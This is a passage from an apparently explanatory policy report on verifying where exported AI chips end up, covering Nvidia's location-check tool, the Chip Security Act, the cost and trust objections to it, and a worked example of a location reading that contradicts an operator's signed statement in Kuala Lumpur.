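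Nvidia says more than 100,000 chips are already covered, but no outsider has checked that figure. For comparison, at $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed spent would buy about 120,000 chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered models, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for refusing. An operator that has all the chips it needs may therefore have little reason to comply quickly. Nvidia also published no accuracy figure with the requirement, so BIS should test the tool at sites it has already inspected before relying on the tool elsewhere.

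### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the committee's version as light regulation because it doesn't make companies build in location tracking or a remote off switch. The Commerce Secretary could also waive some requirements that might harm American competitiveness.

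*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of that version. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as is practicable, allow reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

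The definition is broad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals (a ping is a short message sent by a landmark) as possible mechanisms. If the Commerce Department required pings, the government would gain evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word, but if it accepted attestations, the Act would mostly add another signed statement to the file. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so an operator could prepare for them. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that this is a serious weakness.

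The Act would also require a reporting rule to be issued within a year. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, and would then have to report the failure to BIS. They would have to report a chip that stopped responding even if nobody had evidence that it was in China.

The deadlines are longer than those in the original bill of May 2025, which allowed 180 days for both requirements. The Commerce Department would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so they might not take effect until about four years after the Act passed.

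Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to pass, but negotiators had not yet released the final text. If it becomes law that month, its first requirements will be due by December 2027.

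### Security, cost and trust

Opponents worry that location checks would make chips less secure. Nvidia has insisted that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors, but the Chinese authorities have questioned that claim. The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the bill, replies that the Act forbids such features. However, the wording it quotes, from an earlier version, only prevents anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. It doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one.

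The Fund's technical argument is stronger. A ping doesn't need access to the customer's data or control over the chip, and manufacturers can add the function openly in a software update. Any new program on a server could still contain a bug that attackers might exploit, but publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with its program, lets customers look for bugs themselves.

The location data could be sensitive too, because it could reveal the address of a secret data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a chip could measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area. This would require more secure hardware than an ordinary ping does, because the person checking would have to trust the chip's own calculation.

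#### Whether it is feasible and affordable

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had taken a different view in private. He summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America, but they never put it in writing. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool supports Foster's account. "Untested" is a fairer objection than "infeasible", since none of the published trials covers a large fleet of AI chips.

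Some opponents argue that changing a chip's design takes two or three years. Supporters reply that existing chips need only new software. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that this software could take as little as six months. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing it below $1 million, with another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The landmark figure is the price of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. Even the highest figure is less than the $19.2 million price of the 512 accelerators in the Philippine example.

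These estimates leave out the operators' costs. Each operator would have to let the messages through its firewall, keep the software running and explain every chip that doesn't respond. A data centre that stays off the internet for security can't take part. The CAIS Action Fund says these sites could choose on-site audits instead, which would protect their security but cost much more per visit.

#### Whether foreign buyers would accept it

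A foreign government may not want an American agency to know where its computers are. Transformer reports a concern that buyers would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which would reduce American sales and influence. Better engineering can't fully resolve this concern, because a buyer who trusts the software today may still worry about what a later US government will demand.

IAPS replies that location checks could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. That argument has become more relevant since November 2026, when most Malaysian buyers began to need a licence. If BIS approved licences faster for operators that accepted daily checks, many might prefer the checks. But BIS has not offered this. Until it does, foreign operators would bear the burden of the checks as well as the licence, so their objection is reasonable.

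### Five methods compared

| Method | What it proves | When | Who must cooperate | Main failure | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance papers | Who made which claims, and which deals officials approved | On the date of each paper | Seller, buyer and issuers | A genuine paper names a false buyer, or the facts change | Low cost; in use |
| Customer checks | Who appears to own and run the buyer or tenant | Before a sale or rental, and at each repeat | Customer, registries, landlord or power company | Hidden owners and users | Low for routine checks, higher with a visit; in use |
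| Inspections | Which machines are present and working | On the day of the visit | Operator, and often the host government | The operator has time to prepare | High cost per site; in use, but few |
| Registers | Who should have each chip, and where | Since the last update | Manufacturer and every later owner | Owners don't report a sale | Moderate cost to keep current; proposed |
| Location checks | Roughly where a running chip is | At each reply, possibly every day | Chip maker, operator and landmark hosts | The chip is silent or the reply is slow | Millions of dollars a year worldwide; early products |

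Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ten methods. They rate on-site inspections and delay-based location checks as "high", the top rating, customer checks as "medium", and checks on export documents as "low". These ratings are informed judgements, as nobody has measured how many diversions each method catches. Grunewald works for IAPS, which has promoted location checks since 2024, but the paper discusses the weaknesses of location checks at length.

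A high rating for location checks means only that they reliably show where a chip is. Suppose a company with a parent in Shenzhen rents 800 H100s in Kuala Lumpur. The rental could be illegal even though every daily reading would correctly place the chips in Kuala Lumpur.

Provenance papers don't show where chips are now, because a licence looks the same after someone has moved the chips to China. Customer checks, inspections and registers also go out of date, and even an inspector beside the servers may not be able to tell who is using them.

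Provenance papers and location checks work particularly well together, because a paper contains a specific claim about where a chip is, and a location check can test that claim repeatedly at little cost. Checking who uses the chip requires separate customer checks and usage records.

### A reading that contradicts a paper

Suppose that in March 2027 an American exporter ships 64 servers, each with eight B200s, to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. BIS attaches three conditions to the licence. The operator must let the chips respond to landmark servers every day, confirm in writing each month that every server is at the site, and admit inspectors. The exporter gives BIS the chips' serial numbers.

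Through August, all 512 chips answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, which places them no more than 300 km away. On 1 September the operator's director signs the monthly statement, listing all 64 servers. Two days later, the 32 chips from four of the servers take 45 milliseconds to answer the same landmark. The longer delay alone doesn't prove that they moved, but they also answer a landmark in Hong Kong in 4 milliseconds, so they are at most 600 km from Hong Kong. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Hong Kong, so the reading and the signed statement can't both be right.

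Any location reading can be false, so the landmarks should repeat the measurement over several days before anyone makes an accusation. If the result stays the same, BIS sends an inspector with the serial numbers of the four servers. The readings let the inspector ask for those specific machines, whereas a random check of ten of the 64 servers would miss all four about half the time. If the servers are gone, the statement becomes evidence against the director who signed it.

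A careful smuggler would disconnect the servers before moving them, and the landmarks would then receive nothing from 32 chips. The licence should therefore treat a week of unexplained silence like a contradictory reading. The operator could first show the servers in a live video call, with an auditor choosing which racks to show. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking the owner to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This works for offline chips, and the short deadline makes it hard to bring one back from another country in time. It shouldn't disrupt the data centre much, because operators already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s a year. If the operator can't produce the chip or show the servers, the inspector goes to the site.

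#### The duty to act on the reading

American law already gives the exporter a reason to respond. The reading is a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before selling to the operator again. The EAR also forbid a company to service goods it knows were illegally exported or transferred, which would stop the exporter from repairing the four servers. But these rules don't generally require an exporter to collect location readings after delivery or report a suspicious one to BIS.

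In this example, the licence conditions fill that gap by requiring the operator to keep the chips responding to location checks and to account for any that stop. Those conditions would not cover chips shipped to a country where no export licence is required, such as the Philippines. The Chip Security Act's reporting rule would cover those exports too, if Congress passes the Act and the Commerce Department chooses a mechanism that produces location readings.

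Malaysia could add a duty modelled on the EU's Deforestation Regulation, under which a "substantiated concern" stops a large downstream firm from selling. A Malaysian chip law could treat a repeated contradictory reading as such a concern and bar the operator from selling or renting out any of the remaining 60 servers until it explained where the other four were. Officials could enforce the ban without proving that the missing servers had reached China, and the lost rent would give the operator a strong reason to answer quickly.

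A compulsory duty also avoids a perverse incentive in the American rules. Legal risk under those rules depends heavily on what an exporter knows, so a company that collects location data takes on a risk that a competitor without the data avoids. Its lawyers could reasonably hesitate to recommend a voluntary system. Nvidia has already taken on some of this risk, because the readings from Fleet Intelligence go to its own cloud service. If those readings show a customer's chips in the wrong country, Nvidia will find it much harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect diversion.
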